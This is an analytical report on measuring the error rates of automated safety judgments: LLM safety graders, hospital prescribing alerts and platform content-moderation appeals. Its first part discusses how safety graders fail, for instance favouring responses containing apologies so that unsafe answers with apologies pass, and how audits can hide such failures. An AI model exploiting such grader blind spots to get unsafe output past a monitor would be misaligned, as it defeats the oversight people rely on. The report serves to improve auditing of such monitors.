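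Length mattered much less. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used a model to lengthen responses without changing their meaning. Most graders that reacted preferred the shorter version, and in the pairs from different models the shift was below 2.5 points. This goes against a common belief that language-model graders reward long answers. Graders in earlier studies may have preferred longer answers because those answers also contained more information.

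An ordinary blind audit may not reveal a grader's bias toward apologies. Llama 3 70B agreed with the human majority on 71% of pairs, the best result of any single model, but it strongly favoured responses with apologies. Command R Plus was almost unaffected by apologies but agreed on only 62%. If nearly all the safe responses in an audit sample contain apologies and the unsafe ones don't, a grader that only checks for apologies will score well. An auditor can guard against this by reporting results separately for unsafe responses that contain an apology and safe ones that don't.

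Agreement also varied by subject. All 11 models agreed with people on fewer than 60% of the pairs about self-harm, although there were only 108 of those. Some disagreement was noise in the graders, since GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its answers when it judged the same pairs again with the same settings.

Rare categories need particular attention because they barely affect the overall agreement rate. In a pilot for *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a grader agreed with the human label on 72% of 54 items. Labelling every item as free of risk would have scored 80%, and the grader matched the human label on none of the 11 items that carried a risk label. One person wrote and labelled the items, so the exact figures mean little, but a company that looked only at the 72% would have missed the grader's failure on those 11 items.

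### When the human label is wrong

Every error rate so far depends on the human labels being correct. The three misses in the SARSteer audit could all be annotators' mistakes, and the annotators may have overlooked other unsafe responses that the grader also passed.

Having two people label the same items helps estimate the size of this problem. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI models, pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88.9% of responses, while annotators agreed with the grader on 86.7%. The remaining 13.3% can include annotators' mistakes as well as the grader's. If people and the grader make mistakes independently, and equally often in both directions, each person is wrong on about 6% of the responses and the grader on about 8%. If they tend to get the same responses wrong, the true error rates are higher, but the agreement rates alone can't show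 whether they do.

Some disagreements arise because the grader and the human apply different rubrics, and neither has made a mistake. This can happen when a response gives a little relevant information surrounded by warnings, or instructions with important steps missing. Schwinn and colleagues used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted level 3 (partial compliance) and above as harmful. Their labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked. A grader whose rubric requires usable instructions would disagree with many of these labels even if it applied that rubric perfectly.

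Where the line is drawn between safe and unsafe can change the measured error rates considerably. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) studied safety graders on Chinese questions and answers. One of them, Qwen3Guard, has a middle verdict for disputed cases. Counting those verdicts as unsafe raised its catch rate from 45% to 60% and its false alarm rate from 7% to 15%. Auditors should therefore decide how to count borderline cases before anyone compares the labels. Keeping the original levels in the log would also let the company see whether the disagreements are mostly about level 3 or about responses that should have been clear.

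Blind adjudication can resolve some of the rest, but a single adjudicator adds only one more opinion, as the third judge at TREC did, so difficult categories may need several people. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a blind second pass upheld 58 of 74 apparent misses and 8 of 10 apparent false alarms.

However, relabelling only the disagreements can only raise the grader's measured accuracy, because with two possible labels every change turns a disagreement into an agreement. Mistakes that the person and the grader share stay hidden. Medical researchers call this approach discrepancy analysis, and the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says that it is typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates. In *DailySafe*, the researchers inspected the disagreements case by case before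 reporting 89.7% agreement between Claude Opus 5.5 and people, so that figure may be somewhat too high.

The solution is to also adjudicate a random sample of the responses on which the grader and annotators agree. In the SARSteer audit, they agreed on 454 responses. If both were wrong on 2% of those, the grader would have made about 9 errors beyond the 46 apparent ones. An adjudicator who checked 100 of the 454 would expect to find about two of these errors, and each would count as four or five in the corrected table.

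## Overridden medication alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have the longest record of people overriding automated safety warnings. Researchers have studied the alerts in prescribing software since at least 2000, often reviewing patients' records to judge whether doctors were right to override an alert. These reviews are rarely blind, because the reviewers usually know what the doctor did.

### How a prescription triggers an alert

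When a doctor orders a drug, the software uses fixed rules to check the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and test results. One such rule is that a patient whose kidneys work poorly needs a lower dose. If the order breaks a rule, the software shows an alert, which amounts to an "unsafe" verdict. An order that triggers no alert is in effect graded "safe".

A hard stop prevents the doctor from continuing with an order, while a soft stop lets her cancel the order, change it or override the alert by going ahead. Some systems ask her to pick a reason for the override from a menu or type one. Passive alerts only show a line of text beside the order, so she overrides them by leaving the order as it is.

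Override rates depend heavily on how easily a doctor can proceed with a prescription after an alert. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that mandatory alerts at one hospital stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, while warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders 1.0%. The hospital used reminders for some less serious problems, which explains part of the difference.

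A doctor who overrides an alert may agree with it but accept the risk, as a developer may when lifting a block on a coding agent. One of the two most common reasons doctors give for overriding an alert is that they will monitor the patient. If a doctor keeps the drug but orders an extra blood test because of the alert, the alert was useful, even though it is recorded as overridden.

### Override rates and chart reviews

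Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, compared 23 studies. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The results also varied widely within each type of alert:

| Alert type | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
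| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Even these ranges are slightly too narrow, because a study the review lists found that only 12% of kidney alert overrides were appropriate. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm, and all five found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

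Two of the studies, both from intensive care units, show that the override rate is a poor measure of the quality of clinicians' decisions. In one, clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts and 87.5% of those overrides were appropriate, so they wrongly overrode about 12% of all kidney alerts. In the other, they overrode 74.4% and 27% of those overrides were appropriate, so they wrongly overrode about 54% of all kidney alerts.

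The lowest figure in the overall range, 29.4%, comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014). The alerts covered nephrotoxic drugs, which can damage the kidneys, and drugs that build up in the body when the kidneys work poorly. At 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals, prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts (78.2%). The team sampled 300 overrides, was able to analyse 289 and judged 85 of them appropriate (29.4%). Most of these 85 involved patients whose kidney function had dipped only temporarily or was close to the threshold.

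The two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.93, far higher than most human labellers reached in the audits of safety graders. They used written criteria for what counted as appropriate, which six clinicians had revised on a trial sample until they agreed on over 90% of cases. But one reviewer had extracted the relevant facts from each record before the other judged the case, which probably made agreement easier.

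Cho and colleagues sampled only from prescribers who had received more than 20 kidney alerts in three years. These 40 of the 584 prescribers overrode 90.5% of their alerts, while the others overrode 70% on average. The 29.4% therefore may not apply to most of the prescribers.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examines alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh and separately assesses whether each one should have appeared. Doctors there overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts in two and a half years. Nearly 80% of the alerts concerned duplicate drugs. For example, a doctor who orders warfarin tablets of different strengths to make up a nine-milligram dose can trigger several such alerts.

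Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 overridden alerts. They found that 246 (80%) had appeared correctly under the system's own rules, and that doctors had been right to override 244 (79%). These groups add up to 490, so at least 183 alerts (60%) must belong to both. In those cases, the software applied its rule correctly and the doctor was still right to override the alert. The fault lay with the rule, as it did when the hypothetical grader flagged a chatbot for repeating the package leaflet.

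The pharmacists reviewed about as many allergy alerts as duplicate alerts, although duplicates were almost 300 times as common. Weighting each type by its real frequency raises the share of appropriate overrides from 79% to about 87%, but that estimate depends mostly on 37 duplicate alerts. Only 62% of the drug allergy overrides in the sample were appropriate, which suggests that roughly 4,200 of all 11,122 drug allergy overrides were not. The overall override rate can't reveal this problem, because it would have fallen only from 95.2% to 94.9% if doctors had heeded every drug allergy alert.

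*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between correct rules and useful alerts. Pharmacists checked 647 alerts at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, nearly all of which the software had classed as severe. The medical content was correct in 535 (82.7%), but only 105 of those mattered for the patient. The hospital had already adapted the software and switched off 12 of the 19 kinds of check it could run.

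### Judging the alert and the response separately

Researchers eventually used a two-by-two table to record whether each alert was appropriate and whether the doctor's response was. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) applied this table to 382 passive alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse set the criteria and reviewed the records.

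The examples in the table below use a different alert, which Bauer and colleagues mention. Candesartan lowers blood pressure, and spironolactone is a common treatment for heart failure. Both can raise blood potassium, which is dangerous if the level is already high. The numbers are Park and colleagues' counts.

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate alert | Potassium is high, and the doctor cancels the spironolactone: 13 | Potassium is high, and the doctor prescribes it anyway: 15 |
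| Inappropriate alert | Potassium is normal, and the doctor prescribes it: 340 | Potassium is normal, and the doctor withholds a drug the patient needs: 8 |

Doctors overrode 355 of the 382 alerts (92.9%), and 340 of those overrides (96%) were justified. Reviewers couldn't judge the response in 6 cases.

The 25 most frequent overriders in Cho and colleagues' Boston study had almost the same override rate as doctors in Seoul, 95.0%, but only 28.4% of their overrides were appropriate. They wrongly overrode about 68 of every 100 alerts, compared with about 4 in Seoul. The studies used different criteria and covered different drugs, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. An override rate above 90% reflected mostly bad alerts in Seoul but mostly bad decisions in Boston, at least by the reviewers' criteria.

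The Seoul doctors overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts, a wrongful override rate of 54% (95% interval about 34% to 72%; top row of the table). The paper reports that 92.4% of all responses were appropriate, but a doctor who ignored every alert would have done about as well, because 92.7% of the alerts were inappropriate.

The table also includes the harm done when a doctor obeys a bad alert, which override rates don't measure. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of an almost-hard stop against combining the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic. Some patients got a necessary antibiotic late, and others stopped warfarin when they shouldn't have. The researchers ended the trial early.

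Park and colleagues' counts are uncertain. Agreement between the reviewers (kappa) was only 0.47 for the alerts and 0.28 for the responses, and the sample came from 20 alerts that doctors overrode especially often. The definition of an appropriate alert also included whether it had helped the doctor, so ignored alerts may have been less likely to count as appropriate.

The study also found that its override log undercounted overrides. According to the log, doctors had heeded 182 of the 382 alerts. But the team read the records and found that many doctors had deleted an order after an alert and then entered it again. If a repeat of the same order within 48 hours counts as an override, doctors heeded at most 27 of those 182 alerts. A coding agent's log could mislead in the same way if a user rejects a command and then runs it herself.

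Alerts can be worthwhile even if doctors override most of them, because the few they heed may prevent serious mistakes. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58. But most of the studies were weak, and alerts improved prescribing in 8 of the 13 randomised trials, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than one would infer from the total of 58.

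### Does alert fatigue explain the overrides?

Researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, but they use the term for different things. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is overload, in which clinicians get so many alerts that they can't pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert as they get used to it.

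The study covered 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they saw per visit, and 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of visits made no difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't fall over time. These results support overload more than desensitisation as the explanation, at least for reminders. The study could show little about drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate had almost no room to fall.

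The result for repeats is hard to interpret. A repeat was an alert that the same clinician received again for the same patient within a year. A clinician who ignores a vaccination reminder will probably see it again at the next visit, so ignored reminders may cause repeats as well as result from them. Other studies have mixed results. Ancker and colleagues cite a review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and a study in which the response to one alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which is consistent with desensitisation.

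A simpler explanation than fatigue is that most alerts are irrelevant. If more than nine in ten don't matter for the patient, a doctor who reads every one carefully will still override most of them. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) provides some evidence that doctors respond to the particular case. It covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts, and the rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 60% (845 of 1,412) when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% (37 of 949) when the patient hadn't. Fatigue can't easily explain that difference, because tired clinicians would presumably dismiss the alert in both situations.

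Removing irrelevant alerts can also make prescribing safer. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* describes a trial with 9,887 intensive care patients in which the software showed doctors only highly relevant interaction alerts. Patients received 12–14% fewer high-risk drug combinations. The alerts became both fewer and more relevant, so it is unclear which change mattered more. Fatigue may still play a part, since over half of the physicians surveyed in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) said they sometimes delete alerts without reading them thoroughly.

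Doctors can override an alert quickly without being careless. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. One compared clearing alerts to "whack-a-mole", but many said they could recognise familiar alerts from the title or layout and dismiss them without feeling fatigued. Some alerts that they dismissed quickly had still made them think. A company therefore can't tell from click speed alone whether its reviewers are paying attention.

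### Menu reasons and free text

Override reasons chosen from a menu are easy to count but often uninformative. In the Riyadh hospitals, doctors chose "physician approved override" for 43% of overrides, which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. For another 38%, they chose an option stating that no reason had been selected. They entered free text in only 0.3% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

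More specific menu reasons can also be unreliable. In Cho and colleagues' study, the most common reason was that the patient had tolerated the drug in the past, but reviewers judged only 58 of 180 overrides with this reason to be appropriate. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that many menu reasons described the alert as inaccurate. Clinicians used others to pass responsibility to a colleague, who often had no way of seeing the reason.

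Free-text comments can contain objections that the designers of a menu of override reasons didn't think of. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians who overrode it mostly chose menu reasons about what they would do next, such as repeating the measurement or reviewing the chart. In 98 free-text comments, some clinicians wrote that they disagreed with the recommendation, that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, or that the alert disrupted their work. Those comments would be more useful than the menu choices for improving the alert, although the clinicians who write them may be unusually annoyed.

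### Finding broken alerts

At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student happened to notice that some override comments sounded angry, and several of the alerts they were about turned out to be faulty. *Cranky comments*, by Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, describes a systematic search for such faults. Of the 282 rules that had triggered an alert between May 2015 and March 2017, 120 had at least ten comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of these rules and checked the patient's record and the rule's logic where necessary.

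The team classified 62 of the 120 rules as broken and another 13 as working but in need of improvement. These 75 rules made up 27% of all 282. The team counted a rule as broken if even one alert contradicted its stated logic, so some of the 62 may have worked most of the time. The team didn't investigate rules with fewer than ten comments, which may also have had faults.

One rule warned about patients taking digoxin, a heart drug, if their potassium was low or nobody had measured it in 90 days. Doctors complained that the potassium was normal. The alert appeared whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (the blood cells in the sample had burst) where the software expected a number. Fixing this cut the alerts from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the software listed that drug in a different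 class. A third called for blood tests for patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops.

Aaron and colleagues compared three ways of deciding which rules to check first:

| Method of ranking the rules | Faulty rules among the top 20 | Ranking score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments containing irritated words or punctuation | 16 | 0.723 |
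| Share of comments that a trained classifier marked as worth investigating | 17 | 0.738 |

A random order would have put about 12 faulty rules in the top 20, so the number of comments was useless for finding them. A simple list of irritated words worked almost as well as the classifier, which needed a person to label comments first. The scores probably overstate how well both of these methods work, since the reviewer had also used the comments to decide what to investigate. The hospital group chose the word list and now emails every comment to the responsible team each day, with the irritated ones highlighted. Elsewhere, *Why do users override alerts?* (2024) used a language model to summarise 3,919 such comments on eight alerts.

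Some bad alerts follow their own logic. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that asked nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list instead of the reason for admission, and it appeared only after nurses had completed an assessment.

Comments can't help when an alert fails to appear, because there is nothing to override. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found this kind of failure particularly hard to detect. For example, if a hospital changes its code for a drug, a rule that still looks for the old code will stop working, and doctors may assume that their prescriptions are safe. In the same study's survey of 29 chief medical information officers, 93% had experienced at least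 one malfunction, according to Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems*. Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says* reports that 62% blamed a software upgrade and 62% blamed a change to codes or data fields.

A hospital can detect many of these failures by counting how often each alert appears and looking for sudden changes. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison of six statistical methods, all of which found known malfunctions in four alert systems. But an alert that has been wrong since its introduction may appear at a steady rate, so Aaron and colleagues recommend using both counts and comments.

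### What carries over to AI safety graders

Doctors often have information that the software lacks, such as how long a patient has taken the same painkiller, and so do developers supervising an agent in their own files. But someone correcting labels in a review queue usually works from the same text as the grader. If she overrides 90% of its flags, the cause is more likely to be a bad grader, a bad rubric or careless reviewing than information the grader lacked.

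Doctors can also harm a patient by ignoring a good alert or following a bad one, whereas the ratings in the mammography experiment affected no patient. This responsibility gives doctors a reason to think for themselves, but it also means that an override records a treatment decision as well as a judgement about the alert. The pharmacist at the health chatbot company only decides whether an answer broke the rubric, so her overrides should be easier to interpret, even though she has less at stake.

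Alert logs omit the problems that the software missed, just as a queue of flagged answers omits those that a grader missed. At Erlangen, pharmacists also reviewed patients' medication as a whole, and 158 of their 244 interventions (65%) addressed problems that the software had not prompted them to act on. Some of these gaps may have arisen because the hospital had switched off certain checks, but an analysis of overrides could not have found any of them.

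The company could adopt the Riyadh study's two questions. For a sample of overrides, an adjudicator would record whether the grader had applied the rubric as written and whether its verdict was right for that conversation. If the grader usually applied the rubric as written but reached the wrong verdict, the company should change the rubric before it tries a better model. An optional comment box would help explain the overrides, provided someone reads the comments.

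The company should also count flags separately for each criterion. If a software update removed numbers from the transcripts that the grader receives, the grader would stop flagging overdoses, and the pharmacist might notice only a shorter queue.

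## Appeals against automated content moderation

When a social media platform's classifier removes a post, a person often reviews the decision only if the user appeals, whereas a doctor decides about every alert that appears on her screen. Appeals produce very many overrides, but users choose which decisions a reviewer sees, and most never appeal.

The most detailed figures come from the European Union. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) entitles users to contest a platform's decision, first with the platform and then before an independent body, and requires platforms to publish the results. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Because this figure covers only contested decisions, it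 doesn't show that 30% of all the platforms' decisions were wrong.

### From removal to restoration

Suppose a classifier removes a photographer's picture of a nude with blurred nipples, which the platform's rules allow. The platform must give her its reasons and tell her how to contest the decision. Many people in her position don't appeal because they have abandoned the account, don't care about the post, or don't understand which rule they supposedly broke. A photographer who finds clients through the platform is more likely to appeal, as is a spammer who knows his post broke the rules but thinks he has nothing to lose.

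*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of the platforms' official filings for the second half of 2025, counts 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", 1.52 million of them by YouTube. The threat of suspension presumably deters some people with good cases too.

If the photographer appeals, the platform reviews its own decision. Users whose posts it restores have no reason to go further, so independent bodies see mostly cases in which the platform stood by its decision. Platforms rejected about 27.6 million complaints in that half-year, but users took only 14,989 disputes to independent bodies, or about one for every 1,800 rejections.

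Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains how one such body works. The photographer fills in a form in one of seven languages, and the Centre checks whether the dispute falls within its scope, as about half do. It then asks the platform for the picture. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the photographer's favour by default. If the platform sends the picture, the Centre's staff decide whether the platform followed its own policies. A removal that follows a bad policy therefore counts as correct, which makes this a narrower question than the one in the Seoul hospital study, where reviewers judged the alert and the doctor's response separately.

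Even then, the platform may not restore the picture, because these decisions aren't binding. In one real case, a photographer from Czechia disputed the removal of a picture like this in December 2025, the Centre sided with him or her, and Meta restored it to Facebook in March 2026. But the Centre also issued more than 1,000 decisions on posts that three civil society groups had reported as hate speech, and it knows of only a handful of cases in which a platform acted on a decision.

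### The error rates that a reversal rate allows

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 3% of the removals, and reviewers reverse half of the appealed removals. Users then file 30,000 appeals, and the platform restores 15,000 posts. Assume for now that the reviewers are always right.

If everyone whose post was wrongly removed appealed, the 15,000 removals reversed on appeal were the only mistakes, and the error rate is 1.5%. If all 970,000 removals that nobody appealed were wrong too, the error rate is 98.5%. The appeals are compatible with any rate in between. If users are at least as likely to appeal a wrongful removal as a justified one, which seems reasonable, the upper limit falls to 50%, which still leaves a very wide range.

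Where the true rate lies depends on how many of the wronged users appeal:

error rate = (share of removals appealed × share of appeals that succeed) / share of wrongful removals appealed

The numerator here is 3% × 50%, or 1.5%.

| Share of wrongful removals that users appeal | Wrongful removals | Error rate among removals | Wrongly removed posts that stay down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15,000 | 1.5% | 0 |
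| 30% | 50,000 | 5% | 35,000 |
| 10% | 150,000 | 15% | 135,000 |
| 5% | 300,000 | 30% | 285,000 |
| 3% | 500,000 | 50% | 485,000 |

The reversal rate is 50% in every row. This is a form of verification bias in which users, rather than doctors, choose which cases are reviewed. A platform that counted every unappealed removal as correct would also report 98.5% accuracy in every row.

Reviewers' mistakes change even the minimum error rate. If reviewers restore all wrongly removed posts but also 30% of those that broke the rules, about 8,600 of the appealed removals were wrong, and the minimum error rate is 0.9%. If they restore only 80% of the wrongly removed posts and 10% of those that broke the rules, about 17,100 were wrong, and the minimum is 1.7%.

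Reviewing a random sample of the unappealed removals narrows the range much more, and a few hundred reviews would reveal more about the classifier's error rate than the 30,000 appeals do. If the platform checked 400 of the 970,000 and found 40 wrong, the estimated error rate among all removals would be about 11%, with a 95% interval of roughly 8.5% to 14.5%.

### Reversal rates in the platforms' own reports

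In the second half of 2025, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, very large platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed an outcome. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes. The rates varied enormously among the other services:

| Service | Complaints decided | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
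| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

The analysis overrates the reversal rate when it calls it the closest thing the DSA offers to "a self-graded error rate". YouTube's 9.6% could mean that it makes few mistakes, but it could also mean that it gets many hopeless appeals, as its 1.5 million suspensions for unfounded complaints suggest. If half of its 7.0 million complaints were hopeless, the reversal rate among the rest would be 19%. A strict internal reviewer would also produce a low rate.

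The high rates at the online marketplaces may instead result from new evidence supplied by sellers. A seller whose listing is removed can often submit a safety certificate or proof that the goods are genuine. If the marketplace then restores the listing, the first decision may still have been reasonable given the information available to the classifier.

TikTok's reported accuracy is hard to reconcile with the number of decisions it reversed. In one half-year it removed 112 million items, 93.8% of them automatically, and reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million as platform details 112 million content*. A 2.4% error rate on about 105 million automated removals would mean 2.5 million mistakes, yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. The figures may not conflict, since users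 can also complain about suspended accounts, restricted posts or decisions by human moderators. But an outsider can't tell without knowing how TikTok measured accuracy and how many of the reversals concerned automated removals.

Across the industry, automated decisions have been hard to separate from human ones. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no fully automated actions in the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

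Comparisons over time have similar problems. TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025, a quarter of the number for the second half. New EU reporting templates applied from the second half, so the two counts may not cover the same things. Social Media Today reports about 104 million removals for the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automated and without human review.

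### Disputes decided without the content

Independent bodies should provide better evidence, since they have no interest in defending the platform's decision, but they often can't see the content they are supposed to judge. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions. Its staff had the content in 2,907 of these cases, and they overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of those (59%). In the other 7,378 cases, they didn't have the content, and the user won by default.

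Default decisions don't show whether the platform was right. Counting them as reversals would raise the rate from 59% to 88%. If staff had reviewed all 10,285 cases, the share overturned could have been anywhere between 17% and 88%. The unreviewed cases also differ from the reviewed ones in that most were account suspensions, for which platforms rarely supplied the content. When the Centre did review suspensions, it overturned only 35% of them.

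The European Commission reports that independent bodies overturned 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. The platforms' filings for the second half show that 85.5% of decided disputes went against them. Default decisions could account for much of the gap if the filings count them as losses.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), published in November, gives the newest figures. From October 2025 to September 2026, the Centre received 43,000 disputes and overturned 74% of the decisions for which it could review the content. Google supplied only two of the more than 850 items the Centre requested. The 74% is close to the headline figure of over 75% in the Centre's *Transparency Report* (2025), but the two are not directly comparable because the earlier figure included default decisions.

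The increase in the overturn rate from 59% to 74% doesn't necessarily mean moderation got worse. Scams became the most common subject of eligible disputes in April 2026, and Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud* reports that 86% of more than 1,000 suspected scam posts that platforms had left up broke the rules. But if the overturn rate for everything else had stayed at 59%, scams would have to make up more than half of the reviewed cases to raise the average to 74%. The rate for other disputes has probably risen too, either because platforms made more mistakes or because users and campaign groups got better at picking cases they could win.

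### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation but doesn't set a minimum. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), which examines what a platform's existing records can show about moderation quality, summarizes these rules. Article 15 requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. Article 42 requires separate accuracy indicators for each official language. A 2024 implementing regulation specifies "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content" and requires platforms to explain how they calculated them.

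A platform can estimate precision from a random sample of removed posts, but to estimate recall it must also sample posts that are still online. The required description of the method is therefore as important as the percentages. If a platform calculates precision from successful appeals, it is in effect reporting the 98.5% from the worked example.

Article 20 requires that complaints be decided under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This rules out a system in which one model removes the photographer's picture and another rejects her complaint with no human involvement. The article seems to allow a model to recommend a decision that an employee then approves. An employee who handles hundreds of such recommendations a day would be exposed to automation bias, so her reversals of the first model's decisions would partly reflect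 the second model's recommendations.

### YouTube in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the Covid-19 pandemic and announced that automated systems would remove more videos without human review. It warned creators that some of these removals would be mistakes. That August, the company said it had chosen to remove too much rather than too little. It had accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled, and had assigned extra staff to appeals.

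YouTube's transparency reports give approximately these figures:

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

This is close to a natural experiment because the pandemic, rather than a change in classifier quality, forced YouTube to use less human review. Creators appealed about the same share of removals as before, but their appeals succeeded twice as often, so reinstated videos rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of removals. If wronged creators were as likely to appeal as before, the error rate among removals doubled, and because the number of removals also nearly doubled, the number of wrongful removals roughly quadrupled.

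That assumption may not hold exactly. Creators stuck at home may have had more time to appeal, but they also had less reason to, because YouTube mostly didn't issue strikes, the penalties that can eventually close a channel, for videos removed without human review. The extra staff may have handled appeals differently, and what people posted changed too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, points out that social media use and misinformation both surged. Even so, the success rate doubled when YouTube openly lowered its standards for removal, which is good evidence that the error rate rose. The figures still can't show what the error rate was in either quarter. With 1.4% of removals reinstated, it would have been 14% if 10% of the wronged creators appealed and 4.7% if 30% did.

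### Harmful posts that stay up

A user whose post is removed gets a notice, but a scam that a classifier misses reaches a reviewer only if somebody reports it. People who recognize the scam may scroll past it, and those who believe it have no reason to report it until they have lost money.

According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users currently need 11 to 20 clicks to reach the tools for reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. Under commitments that the European Commission made binding on 30 November 2026, Meta must reduce that to two within four months. It must also give users who appeal a text box and let them attach up to three files. Reports will probably increase, and successful appeals may too, because users can supply context the classifier didn't have. Neither increase would show that Meta's classifiers had got worse.

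In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 2,100 posts that platforms had left up and decided that 63% of them broke the rules. It overturned a smaller share of removals (52%), but this doesn't mean that platforms miss harmful posts more often than they remove harmless ones. Campaign groups do much of the reporting that reaches the Centre, and a group that monitors hate speech knows the rules and can choose clear violations. Most people who appeal a removal can only argue about their own post.

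This also makes differences between languages hard to measure. The Centre sided with digiQ, a Slovak group, in 84% of the cases it reviewed, compared with 64% for the Polish group "Never Again". Most of digiQ's disputes concerned hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or the platforms hadn't assessed at all. Slovak has few speakers, so a classifier may well have had less material to learn from. But the gap could equally arise because the two groups reported different kinds of posts. Many of the Polish disputes concerned posts by prominent politicians, whose wording may be harder to judge. A fair comparison would need random samples of posts in both languages.

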